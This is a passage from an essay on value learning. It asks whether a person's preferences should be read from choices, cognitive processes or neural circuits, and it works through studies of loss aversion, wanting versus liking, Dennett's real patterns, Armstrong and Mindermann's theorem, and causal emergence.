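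The second experiment also raises doubt about whether the weight on losses is a stable value. Both groups saw some of the same gambles. People who mostly saw attractive gambles accepted 13.3 per cent of these shared ones, which were the worst they were offered. The other group accepted 34.6 per cent of them, and for that group they were the best on offer. In the fitted group averages, a dollar lost counted for about as much as $1.80 won in the first group, but only about $0.80 in the second. Like the monkeys' cells that adapt to the range of offers, people seem to judge amounts partly against what they have recently seen. The starting point also changed with experience, and was much closer to rejection among people who had learned that most gambles were bad.

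#### Signs in the body and brain

Other researchers have looked for physical signs of the two main biases. A University of Pennsylvania news release describes an experiment by Feng Sheng, Michael Platt and colleagues, in which 94 people wore eye-tracking headsets while each considered 200 gambles. Most spent longer looking at the possible loss than at the possible gain. Some refused almost any gamble that could lose them money, whatever the amounts, and when they did accept one, their pupils began to widen half a second beforehand. The team linked gaze direction to the weight people put on losses, and pupil widening to their inclination to refuse.

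Sheng later worked on a similar experiment in which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalps of 41 people, described in *Decomposing loss aversion from a single neural signal*. The participants accepted only 26.8 per cent of the gambles. In the fitted model, they typically gave losses about 2.4 times the weight of gains and started closer to the refusal threshold, off the midpoint by about a tenth of the distance between the two thresholds. Removing the starting bias worsened the fit by 1,136, compared with 746 for removing the weight on losses, so the starting bias contributed more to the fit in this study too.

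Wang and colleagues then examined the P3, a wave of electrical activity that peaks within about half a second of a stimulus. Over the front of the head, the P3 was larger before acceptances than before refusals, and this difference was greater in people with a stronger starting bias. Its size also changed about twice as much per unit of possible loss as per unit of possible gain, and this imbalance was greater in people whose choices gave losses more weight. They traced the first effect to the motor cortex, and the second to the striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex, which other studies link to reward.

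If this is right, the two biases have separate sources in the brain. The evidence is still thin, because the sample was small and scalp recordings locate activity only approximately. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of valuation. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* reanalysed several food-choice datasets and found that people may look at an option partly because they have already chosen it, though this could not fully explain how looking time relates to choice. *The attention–aversion gap* treats attention to losses as separate from loss aversion, because people attend more to losses fairly consistently but show loss aversion in their choices only some of the time.

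One earlier study, *Loss Aversion Reflects Information Accumulation, Not Bias* (Clay, Clithero and colleagues, 2017), did not find the starting bias. It used a card game in which the players did not know the odds, and sorted them into three groups by loss aversion. The most loss-averse group had a lower drift rate than the others but the same starting point. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement, because people who must learn the odds as they play have less reason to expect a bad bet than people who have just seen a long run of bad ones.

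A similar split appears in the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. *The art of the deal* found that people selling lottery tickets gave the tickets more weight than buyers did, and that both sides started out inclined to keep things as they were, with buyers at about 0.47 and sellers at about 0.52, where 0.5 is neutral.

The distinction matters to anyone acting for the diner. Suppose she has refused a series of 50-50 bets to win £15 or lose £10. If she refused because she weighs losses heavily, an assistant choosing her insurance should pay extra to protect her from them. If she refused only because she tends to turn down whatever strangers propose, that extra cover would waste her money.

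But the two explanations belong to the same level. Both are parts of one cognitive procedure, and both can be described in terms of the whole person, who may hate losing money or may be in the habit of saying no. The motor cortex and the striatum also belong to the same level as each other. Reading λ from refusals goes wrong because one number has to stand for two causes. An economist could make that mistake without considering neurons, and could correct it by timing people's choices.

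### Wanting and liking

In the experiments on juice and gambles, at least one of the conflicting parts looked like an error or a habit. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has for decades studied a conflict between two parts that both look like values. He argues that the brain has partly separate mechanisms for "wanting", the motivation to get a reward, and "liking", the pleasure of having it.

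Choices and effort reveal wanting. Berridge measures liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats, apes and human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

An animal's choices can indicate that food has lost its value while its facial reactions indicate that the value is unchanged. Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy almost all the dopamine in the striatum of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenters had not fed them by tube. Yet when sugar solution reached their tongues, they licked their lips as much as other rats.

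Wanting can also increase without liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus could make rats eat heartily, but they showed no more signs of enjoying the taste, and some signs of enjoying it less. Mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine levels pursue sweet food more eagerly but don't lick their lips more. Liking depends more on other chemicals than on dopamine. Opioids injected into a small patch of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, make rats respond to sugar as if it tasted better.

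An experiment by Berridge and Mike Robinson shows that an animal can want something it has only ever disliked. Rats learned that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they began to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that produce a strong need for salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salt water since getting the drugs and had found it unpleasant every time before. A stored rating of the lever, like the one that kept the animal pressing for poisoned cheese, could not have changed so quickly without a new taste.

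Terry Robinson and Berridge use the distinction to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated use of a drug makes the wanting system over-responsive to the drug and everything associated with it, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. This would explain why some people pursue a drug harder while enjoying it less. On this theory, the suggestion that an addict's reward system has become miscalibrated means, more exactly, that the dopamine signal no longer matches the pleasure.

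How much a rat's face reveals about its pleasure is debatable. Rats still lick their lips at sugar after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the higher parts of the brain, so the response can be a reflex. Berridge replies that in an intact animal the response varies with hunger, the need for salt, and whether the food once made the animal ill, as one would expect pleasure to. He puts "liking" in quotation marks because he is measuring a reaction, and the conscious feeling may be something more.

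Wanting and liking are a clear example of parts that conflict at one level, since each has its own circuits and chemistry. The conflict remains when the diner is described as a whole person, because people can crave food they no longer enjoy and often say so. Suppose she craves the cake but would enjoy the fruit more. To order her lunch, an observer who reads values from neural circuits would still have to choose between her dopamine signals and the opioid-sensitive patch in her nucleus accumbens, and an observer who reads them from beliefs and desires would have to choose between her craving and her enjoyment.

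## Can prediction and simplicity fix the level?

Scientists often choose between models by weighing how well each one predicts against how much it assumes. An observer using this method would read the diner's values from whichever description of her predicts best for its length. If that description were "she likes cake", her values would be at the intentional level, and if it were an account of her dopamine cells, they would be at the circuit level. The proposal is attractive because the observer needs no prior opinion about what values are. Steiner's competence score and Ku's compression criterion both use a version of it, but each adds rules about which descriptions can compete.

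### Real patterns and the Martians

The best-known defence of the idea is Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). He printed six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Blocks of ten black dots alternated with blocks of ten white ones to form five black bars. He then added random noise, much more to some pictures than to others.

One way to transmit one of these pictures exactly is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the *bit map*. Another way is to describe the bars and then list the exceptions, which are the dots that don't fit them. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits, and if a quarter are wrong it takes about 730, so describing the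 bars still shortens the message. If half are wrong, the list takes all 900 bits, and describing the bars makes the message longer.

Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do. We can easily predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him, but we would have no hope of working it out from the photons that reach his eye. He also imagines a chess-playing computer built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An observer could predict its behavior perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells, or fairly well by looking for a good chess move.

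The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection, which Dennett had discussed in *True Believers*, that beliefs might exist only for observers with human limitations. Martians intelligent enough to follow every particle on Wall Street could predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without the shortcut of treating anyone as having beliefs. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing perfectly objective patterns in human behaviour, which one can describe only from the intentional stance and which support generalisations and predictions.

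Prediction alone cannot put the diner's values at the intentional level, because the Martians' description of her is never wrong and doesn't mention wanting. The choice of level therefore also has to depend on simplicity. The Martians' laws may be short, but to use them the Martians also need the position and motion of every particle in her brain, and that list would be far longer than any record of her lunches.

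### A score in two parts

Information theorists combine the two considerations by measuring both in bits:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the model's mistakes, and the best model has the lowest total. Steiner's score is the number of bits a model saves compared with having no model.

Suppose an observer has three descriptions of the diner and wants to record whether she takes cake or fruit at lunch each day. The intentional description ("she likes cake") takes 20 bits and is right 90 per cent of the time. The cognitive one adds how she uses her memories of earlier slices, takes 60 bits and is right 95 per cent of the time. The circuit one takes 2,000 bits and is right 98 per cent of the time. Correcting their mistakes takes about 0.47, 0.29 and 0.14 bits per lunch, compared with 1 bit for recording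 each choice without a description.

| Lunches recorded | No model | Intentional | Cognitive | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 63 | 2,001 |
| 100 | 100 | 67 | 89 | 2,014 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 489 | 346 | 2,141 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 9,400 | 5,788 | 4,829 |

The best description changes three times as the record grows. The circuit description becomes the best only after about 13,400 lunches, or nearly 37 years of eating at the same counter every day.

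The level of detail in the data matters even more. Suppose the observer also records whether each of 100 neurons fires at lunch. The intentional and cognitive descriptions do not help predict which neurons fire, so with either one the record takes another 100 bits a day. If the circuit description predicts each neuron correctly 90 per cent of the time, it reduces those 100 bits to 47. The circuit description then has the lowest total number of bits after 38 lunches.

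The score identifies the model that best balances prediction and simplicity for a particular set of data. It would be odd to conclude that the diner's values move from her desires to her circuits on the thirty-eighth day, or that this move depends on whether the observer used electrodes. An observer could use only her choices as data, but that already assumes that values are whatever explains choices, and it leaves out any wish that never affects them.

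The example is also a problem for Dennett's comparison with compressed pictures. Nobody could recover the firing of the diner's neurons from "She likes cake", so the sentence is not a compressed record of them. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse holds a related view, that compressibility alone is not enough to judge how real a pattern is.

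#### Two patterns in one person

Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one pattern the right one. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer by placing more bets.

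Dennett applies this to two interpretations of a woman, Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires and predict her equally well in the long run, but one implies that she will decide to kill herself and the other does not. If she does decide this, the second interpreter can treat the failed prediction as noise, just as the first did after being wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. He accepts that there might be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was really hers. Someone trying to help Ella would still need to know whether she wants to live, even if someone betting on her behavior would not.

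The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of one of Dennett's books, mentions a uniqueness proof by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield that lends some support to the view that prediction and simplicity can fix the level. Roughly, the proof shows that for a given stream of data, only one smallest set of states predicts the future as well as possible. This does not settle the dispute between Jones and Brown, because Jones accepts worse predictions in return for a simpler model. The proof also takes the stream of data as given, so it does not determine whether to use the diner's lunches or her neurons as the data.

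### Formal versions of the intentional stance

Several researchers have tried to replace Dennett's informal strategy with a calculation.

#### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, with some rate of mistakes. The observer begins with even odds, considers many possible devices and many possible goals, and updates on the behaviour:

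P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In the most general version, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write down starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Taking logarithms gives the two-part score again.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating when it is too cold" is about as long as the goal description "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead, is a clearer case, because a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

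Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the cell in front of them and their own last move, and the agents headed for one of the balloons. Lower scores mean a better explanation:

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
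| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These scores are natural logarithms, so the gap of about 6.9 for the straight path means an agent is roughly 940 times more probable than a device. On a second path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Agents with a fixed goal scored 92.1 on it, worse than the devices' 64.5, but agents that could change goals scored 30.3. So an observer who did not allow for changes of goal might take the diner for a device if she asked for fruit at breakfast and cake at lunch.

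Given a brain's ordinary inputs and outputs, the method would probably return "agent", for the same reason as with AlphaGo. But it uses only the inputs and outputs, which the observer has to choose. It could return a goal about dishes if the observer chose dishes as the outputs, and might well return "device" if the observer chose the firing of one cell.

The result also depends on whether thinking time counts. If it does not, one of the possible devices is a general-purpose planner with a goal written into it, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner to the description. If it does count, devices are penalized for time spent planning while agents in this framework are not, and almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by doubling the penalty on the length of goals.

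#### A consistency test

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer already knows how the system's internal states change. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the whole state of its world. The observer proposes a map from the system's internal states to beliefs, together with a goal and a model of the world. The interpretation passes if the beliefs always change by Bayes's rule and the system always takes the best action given its beliefs and goal.

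Suppose one state of the diner's brain stands for being 50 per cent sure that the cake is fresh. In the model attributed to her, fresh cake smells good 80 per cent of the time and stale cake 20 per cent. If the cake smells good, her brain must move to a state that stands for being 80 per cent sure. The interpretation fails if the map assigns 70 per cent to the new state.

The map can assign one belief to many internal states, so it can be a coarse-graining. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true. Biehl and Virgo chose these requirements for precision and do not claim they are realistic for living things. A real brain would probably fail under any informative interpretation, because it updates its beliefs only roughly. A looser test might let a brain pass, but it could then accept several maps at different levels, and it has no score for choosing between them.

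#### A goal for everything

The same problem is worse for anyone who looks only at behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) interpret a system by attributing to it a belief about what environment it is in and an event that counts as success there. They allow an interpretation if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial.

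An observer can always interpret a system's deterministic behaviour as the only optimal behaviour, by imagining an environment in which any departure from it permanently prevents the system from succeeding. Partly random behaviour is never the only optimum, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well.

For a brain, this framework gives many interpretations. In one, the diner believes that she will lose all hope unless she takes the cake today and does everything else exactly as she does it. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such attributions are rarely if ever useful, but say that their framework cannot yet rank one interpretation above another. They see their result as a challenge for attempts to detect agents from behaviour, including that of Orseau and colleagues. The obvious response is to give contrived goals a low starting weight because they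 take so long to describe. A separate theorem addresses whether simplicity can solve the problem in this way.

### Simplicity cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The resulting policy is π, so

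*p*(*R*) = π

An observer who knew exactly what the diner would do in every situation would know π, but would still have to split it into what she wants and how well she pursues it. Any *R* is compatible with π, because the observer can always suppose a planner that turns that *R* into π.

The usual remedy is to prefer the shortest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, and show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any:

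- The *indifferent* planner produces π whatever the rewards are, and every reward is 0. The diner wants nothing, and takes the cake anyway.
- The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for everything else. The diner wants to do exactly what she does, so even knocking over the cake was no mistake.
- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for everything else. The diner dislikes everything she does, and unfailingly does it.

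An AI that accepted the first explanation would have no reason to do anything for her. If it accepted the second, it would hold her to her habits, including her mistakes. If it accepted the third, it would try to stop her.

Applying *p* to *R* in any correct pair gives π and takes little extra code, so no correct pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each absurd pair can also be built from π with little extra code, so none needs to be much longer than that program. Suppose the shortest program for the diner's policy is a million bits long, applying a planner takes 50 bits, and building an absurd pair takes 100. Then every correct pair needs at least 999,950 bits, and the absurd ones need at most 1,000,100.

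The sensible explanation, whatever it is, also has an alternative that predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. The observer can construct it by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back. For example, "she likes cake and usually gets what she likes" becomes "she hates cake and usually gets what she hates".

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. The sensible explanation would have to include many exact facts about bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It would also need judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. The conjecture is plausible, but simplicity would fail to select the right explanation even if the absurd ones were equally long.

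Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help. Counting running time still leaves absurd explanations among the simplest, and so does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three of the absurd pairs, but would still let an observer treat the diner as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest. The theorem depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, but defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

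#### What the theorem implies about levels

The theorem concerns how to divide one policy into wants and mistakes, and does not compare levels. Choosing the intentional level does not remove the problem of making that division. The theorem also does not imply that people have no preferences or that nobody can discover them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. They conclude that people must share *normative* assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and which no amount of observation could have taught them.

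Orseau and colleagues make an assumption of this kind. Their framework rules out the anti-greedy diner because they describe agents as choosing the best action apart from occasional mistakes, and they considered only four goals in their experiments. Ku's requirement of instrumental rationality plays the same role. The indifferent diner is just a device, and calling part of her machinery a goal would hardly change the length of her description.

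A finer description can help somewhat. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If an observer could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, the first explanation would be much more plausible.

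That inference works only if the observer has correctly identified which part of Alice's brain represents her chance of winning. Detailed data can rule out mechanisms she does not have, which her choice cannot do. But the data cannot rule out the sign reversal, because an observer can describe the same mechanism as maximizing a number or minimizing its negative.

### Would more brain data make things worse?

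A method for reading values should improve with more data about the person, but the two-part score may get worse. Adding data from 100 neurons to the diner's lunch record was enough to put the circuit description ahead, and adding data on ion channels would favour a biophysical one. An AI that used the score to model her from a complete brain scan might therefore choose an excellent description of her cells that contains nothing recognisable as a want.

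Dennett considers a version of this worry in reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires. Dennett concedes that, in the limit, a neural description is bound to predict more than an intentional one. But he thinks it could be too cumbersome for anyone to want, especially if it was hardly shorter than the bit map. That is a good reason for people to keep talking about desires, but a weaker one for an AI with much more computing power, which would be closer to the Martians' position. As beim Graben notes, understanding the physics does not prevent anyone from also using the intentional stance, and one of the physicists who made the swimming nickel chains joked about their bad temper. But an observer who can describe the diner in terms of desires may still not need to.

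Another reply is that the observer does not have to choose between levels, because a detailed model can include psychological terms wherever they make it shorter. Suppose the observer studies 1,000 diners and needs 2,000 bits to describe each one's circuits. Defining "likes cake" in neural terms takes 500 bits, and recording whether each diner does takes 1 bit. If knowing this shortens each circuit description by 30 bits, the term adds more bits than it saves for a single diner, but gives a net saving of 28,500 bits for all 1,000. More data would then give the observer a reason to keep the psychological term.

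This seems the best answer, but it depends on facts about brains that nobody yet knows. If people who like cake have little in common at the level of circuits, the term doesn't shorten a model of their neurons. Even if it does, the terms that shorten the model most might be "awake", "hungry" or "left-handed". As with Steiner's score, a wish about a rare situation might never save enough bits to be included.

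## Can causal structure fix the level?

Something can predict a choice well without influencing it. The diner's mouth watering at the sight of cake may be a good predictor of her order, but drying her mouth would probably not change what she orders. Someone who wants to know her values presumably cares about what causes her choices, so one proposal is to read her values from the level where those causes lie. Experiments could then help decide between levels, because changing a cause changes its effect, while changing a mere predictor does not.

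### The pigeon that pecks at red

The proposal seems to make biophysics the right level of description. When the diner takes the cake, the physical state of her brain is enough to move her hand, so her liking for cake appears to play no causal role. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended an *exclusion principle* along these lines. Under this principle, if a physical state is sufficient for an action, a mental state that depends on that physical state is not also a cause of the action.

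Another philosopher, Stephen Yablo, described a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It sees a crimson target and pecks. The crimson was enough to make it peck, but it seems wrong to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Yablo's requirement of *proportionality* is that a cause should include enough detail to account for its effect and no more.

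List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this requirement into a test. *F* makes a difference to *G* if *G* is present in every relevantly similar situation where *F* is present, and absent in every one where *F* is absent. Red meets both conditions, but crimson fails the second because the pigeon also pecks at other reds. Similarly, suppose a drug cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking exactly 150 mg fails the second condition because 200 mg would also have worked, and taking more than 50 mg fails the first because 100 mg would not have worked.

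Their main example comes from James Woodward's *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008), which deals with the same problem. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used each neuron's average firing rate to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of spikes produce the same average rate.

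Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit and does so. A particular sequence of spikes realised the intention on that occasion and was sufficient for the reach. Without that exact sequence, another would probably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. It would not have reached without the intention. So the intention passes the test of making a difference to whether the monkey reached, but the exact sequence does not.

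Kim could reply that real causation is production, a stronger relation than making a difference. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production well enough to use it. If production only means that one thing guarantees another, then a man's contraceptive pill would count as causing him not to become pregnant. Making a difference also seems more useful to someone trying to act on the diner's values, because it concerns what would have changed her choice.

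#### How far the test settles the level

The result depends on the facts of each case. If trainers had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson, crimson rather than red would make the difference. Similarly, if a monkey made a very specific movement only after one exact sequence of spikes, the cause would be that sequence rather than the broader intention.

List and Menzies think both levels can also pass the test at once, when the act depends on the intention but would not have occurred if anything else had realised that intention. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account and develops an alternative that casts doubt on this conclusion. Which levels pass depends partly on which situations count as relevantly similar. If the only alternative to a crimson target had been a white one, crimson would have passed along with red.

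A more serious problem is that the test may not single out the intentional level as the place for values. In the monkey example, the intention does better than an exact sequence of spikes. But suppose a pattern of average firing rates, which is also a neural description, always accompanies the intention. The monkey then reaches when the pattern is present and doesn't when it is absent, so the pattern passes too. Proportionality probably rules out most of biophysics as needless detail, but it gives no reason to prefer either a coarse description of circuits or a description in terms of wants. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* argues that beliefs and desires can cause behaviour without necessarily being brain states. If that is right, both the intentional description and the firing-rate description remain candidates.

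Proportionality also requires specifying the effect. If the effect is that the diner takes the cake, her liking for cake may be about the right cause. If the effect is the exact path of her hand, the cause has to include much more about her motor cortex. Nobody thinks that her values include the path of her hand, but an observer who leaves it out has already chosen to describe her behavior by which dish she takes.

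### Measuring causes in bits

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to replace such judgements with a number. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a measure called *effective information*. An experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and observes what comes next. Effective information is the number of bits that the chosen state gives about its effect:

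effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains once the chosen state is known

Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from state 4 it always stays in 4. If the experimenter starts it in each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of log₂4 = 2 bits. Knowing the starting state removes all uncertainty in a quarter of the trials. In the other three quarters, three outcomes remain equally likely, an uncertainty of log₂3 or about 1.58 bits. The score is therefore

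2 − ¾ × log₂3 ≈ 0.81 bits

Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 into one coarse state leaves state 4 as the other. Each coarse state always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets each equally often, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing the starting state removes all of it, so the score is 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher than the detailed one, even though the detailed one leaves nothing out. Hoel calls this *causal emergence*. With seven wandering states instead of three, the detailed score falls to just over half a bit, and it approaches zero as their number grows, while the coarse score stays at 1 bit.

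A coarse description can score lower than a fine one, because having fewer states lowers the maximum possible score. A light switch that controls a bulb scores 1 bit, while a dial with 256 settings, each producing a different brightness, scores 8 bits. A coarse description scores higher only if it removes enough noise, or enough overlap between the effects of different states, to make up for having fewer states.

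#### Which interventions?

The most important criticism concerns the phrase "equally often", which means different things at the two levels. Setting the four detailed states equally often puts the system in state 4 a quarter of the time. Setting the two coarse states equally often puts it there half the time, and in each of the other three states a sixth of the time. The comparison changes if both descriptions get the same interventions:

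| | Four detailed states equally often | Two coarse states equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed description | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Coarse description | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

The coarse description's advantage came from comparing the top left cell of the table with the bottom right cell. More generally, grouping states can only discard information, so a coarse description can never score higher than the detailed one under the same interventions.

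Hoel has a reasonable defence of treating each level separately. An engineer who tests a light switch tries "on" and "off" equally often, and doesn't weight the two positions by how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each. But it is hard to say which set of interventions on a brain would be fair. If we gave equal weight to every physical state of the diner's brain, most of the interventions would set states that no living brain ever enters. If we instead gave equal weight to "wants cake" and "wants fruit", we would be assuming that wants are the right states to set.

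The computer scientist Aaronson writes in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* that a strict reductionist could accept Hoel's reasons for using higher levels, since everyone agrees that these levels help people make predictions and tell useful causal stories. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that the criticism rests on a misunderstanding of the theory. If Aaronson is right, the causal approach depends on predictive usefulness, which could not fix the level by itself.

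#### The 2025 revision

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, no longer looks for a single best level. The theory now starts from two components that many measures of causation share. A cause is *sufficient* to the extent that it makes its effect likely, and *necessary* to the extent that the effect would not occur without it. One version of the new score equals effective information divided by the maximum possible for a description with that number of states.

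Hoel then follows a path from the finest description to coarser ones and credits each step with what it adds to the score. In the four-state example, the finest description scores 0.41. Grouping states 1 and 2 adds 0.17, and including state 3 in the group adds another 0.42, which brings the total to 1. Every level on this path contributes something. In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, the published version of the theory, Hoel (2026) says the brain is probably like this, with neurons, small columns of cortex and whole regions all contributing to how it works.

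The new theory is less sensitive to the choice of interventions. Hoel reports gains at coarse levels even when each state is weighted by how often it naturally occurs, and *Consilience in Causation* finds causal emergence with more than a dozen measures of causation. In the four-state example, though, the robustness comes from dividing by the maximum information possible for the number of states. With the interventions in the right-hand column of the table, both descriptions convey 1 bit. The maximum is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two, so the fine description scores 0.5 and the coarse one now scores 1.

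This can reward the wrong description. The six-state brain from the start had a description that tracked the choice (A → B → C) and another that tracked only whether an ion channel was open. Their scores, with each description's own states set equally often, are as follows:

| Description | Effective information | Score in the revised theory |
|---|---|---|
| All six states | 1.92 bits | 0.74 |
| The choice: A, B, C | 0.92 bits | 0.58 |
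| The ion channel: odd, even | 1.00 bits | 1.00 |

The ion channel scores higher than the choice on both measures, and in the revised theory it scores highest of all. The choice scores lower because different states have the same effect. The hand ends up holding the cake whether it was already holding it or was still on its way. Hoel calls this overlap *degeneracy* and describes it as a mark of systems that settle into the same state from many starting points. But someone pursuing a goal often behaves this way. If the diner gets her cake whether she starts from the door or the counter, and whether or not there is a queue, that is evidence that she wants it. A score that falls when different starting points lead to the same result therefore seems a poor guide to the level at which wants are found.

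The six-state brain has no inputs, and a model with menus and obstacles might give a different ranking. The example still shows that a high causal score does not make a description relevant to choice.

### Levels that need nothing from below

Another approach is to ask whether a level is self-contained. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, start from how software runs on a computer. When a program adds *a* and *b* to get *c*, the result depends on the values of *a* and *b*, not on the electrons in the transistors. A programmer can change *c* just by changing *a* or *b*.

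Let *X* be the detailed description of a system over time and *Z* a coarser one. The coarser level is *informationally closed* if

information that the past of *Z* gives about the future of *Z* = information that the past of *X* gives about the future of *Z*

Finer detail then adds nothing to predictions about the coarse level. Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule may cross to the other chamber. Knowing how many molecules are on the left now helps predict how many will be there later, but also knowing which ones they are doesn't improve the prediction.

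Rosas and colleagues also define *causal closure*. A coarse level is causally closed if its history alone is enough to tell apart detailed histories that differ in what they imply for the coarse future. Someone can then control the coarse level without attending to finer details. They prove that a level formed by coarse-graining is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed.

This is close to the requirement on Ku's implementation maps that two routes must agree, but it also covers systems that involve chance. It gives a more precise version of the hope for scale separation that anyone copying a brain relies on.

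#### Several levels can pass

Closure can hold at several levels at once, so it does not select a single one. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker moving at random around a network of tightly connected communities, two with ten places each and three with twenty. The walker can be described by its exact place, by its community, or only by whether that community is large or small. Under their assumptions about the connections, all three descriptions are self-contained, and each is a coarser version of the one before.

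A brain might likewise have a closed level of firing rates and, above it, a closed level of remembered dishes and comparisons between them. An observer would then know that both levels were legitimate but would still have to decide which one contained the values.

Some levels are closed for uninteresting reasons. Pure noise is closed because no detail of its past helps to predict it, and a quantity that never changes is also closed. Rosas and colleagues filter out many such cases by building the smallest machine that could produce each level's behaviour and discarding levels whose machine has only one state. This filter would not discard the ion channel level in the six-state brain. The channel can start open or shut and never switches, so it stores one bit, and they count storing information as a computation.

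Hoel objects that closure identifies valid descriptions but does not measure what each contributes causally. The objection is fair, although the ion channel also scored higher than the choice on Hoel's own measure.

#### A level without preferences

A closed level may also contain nothing that corresponds to a preference. This is obvious for the gas, but it is also true of the diner. The coarse reading of the diner's eight-state brain has three states: waiting, eating cake and eating fruit. This reading is closed once the menu is known, but none of its states corresponds to a liking for cake.

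The model represents her liking in its arrows. When she is waiting and both dishes are available, the arrow leads to cake. Changing her state from "waiting" to "eating fruit" changes what happens next but does not change any of the arrows. List and Menzies's test cannot identify her liking as a cause within this model either, because the model includes no situation in which she lacks it.

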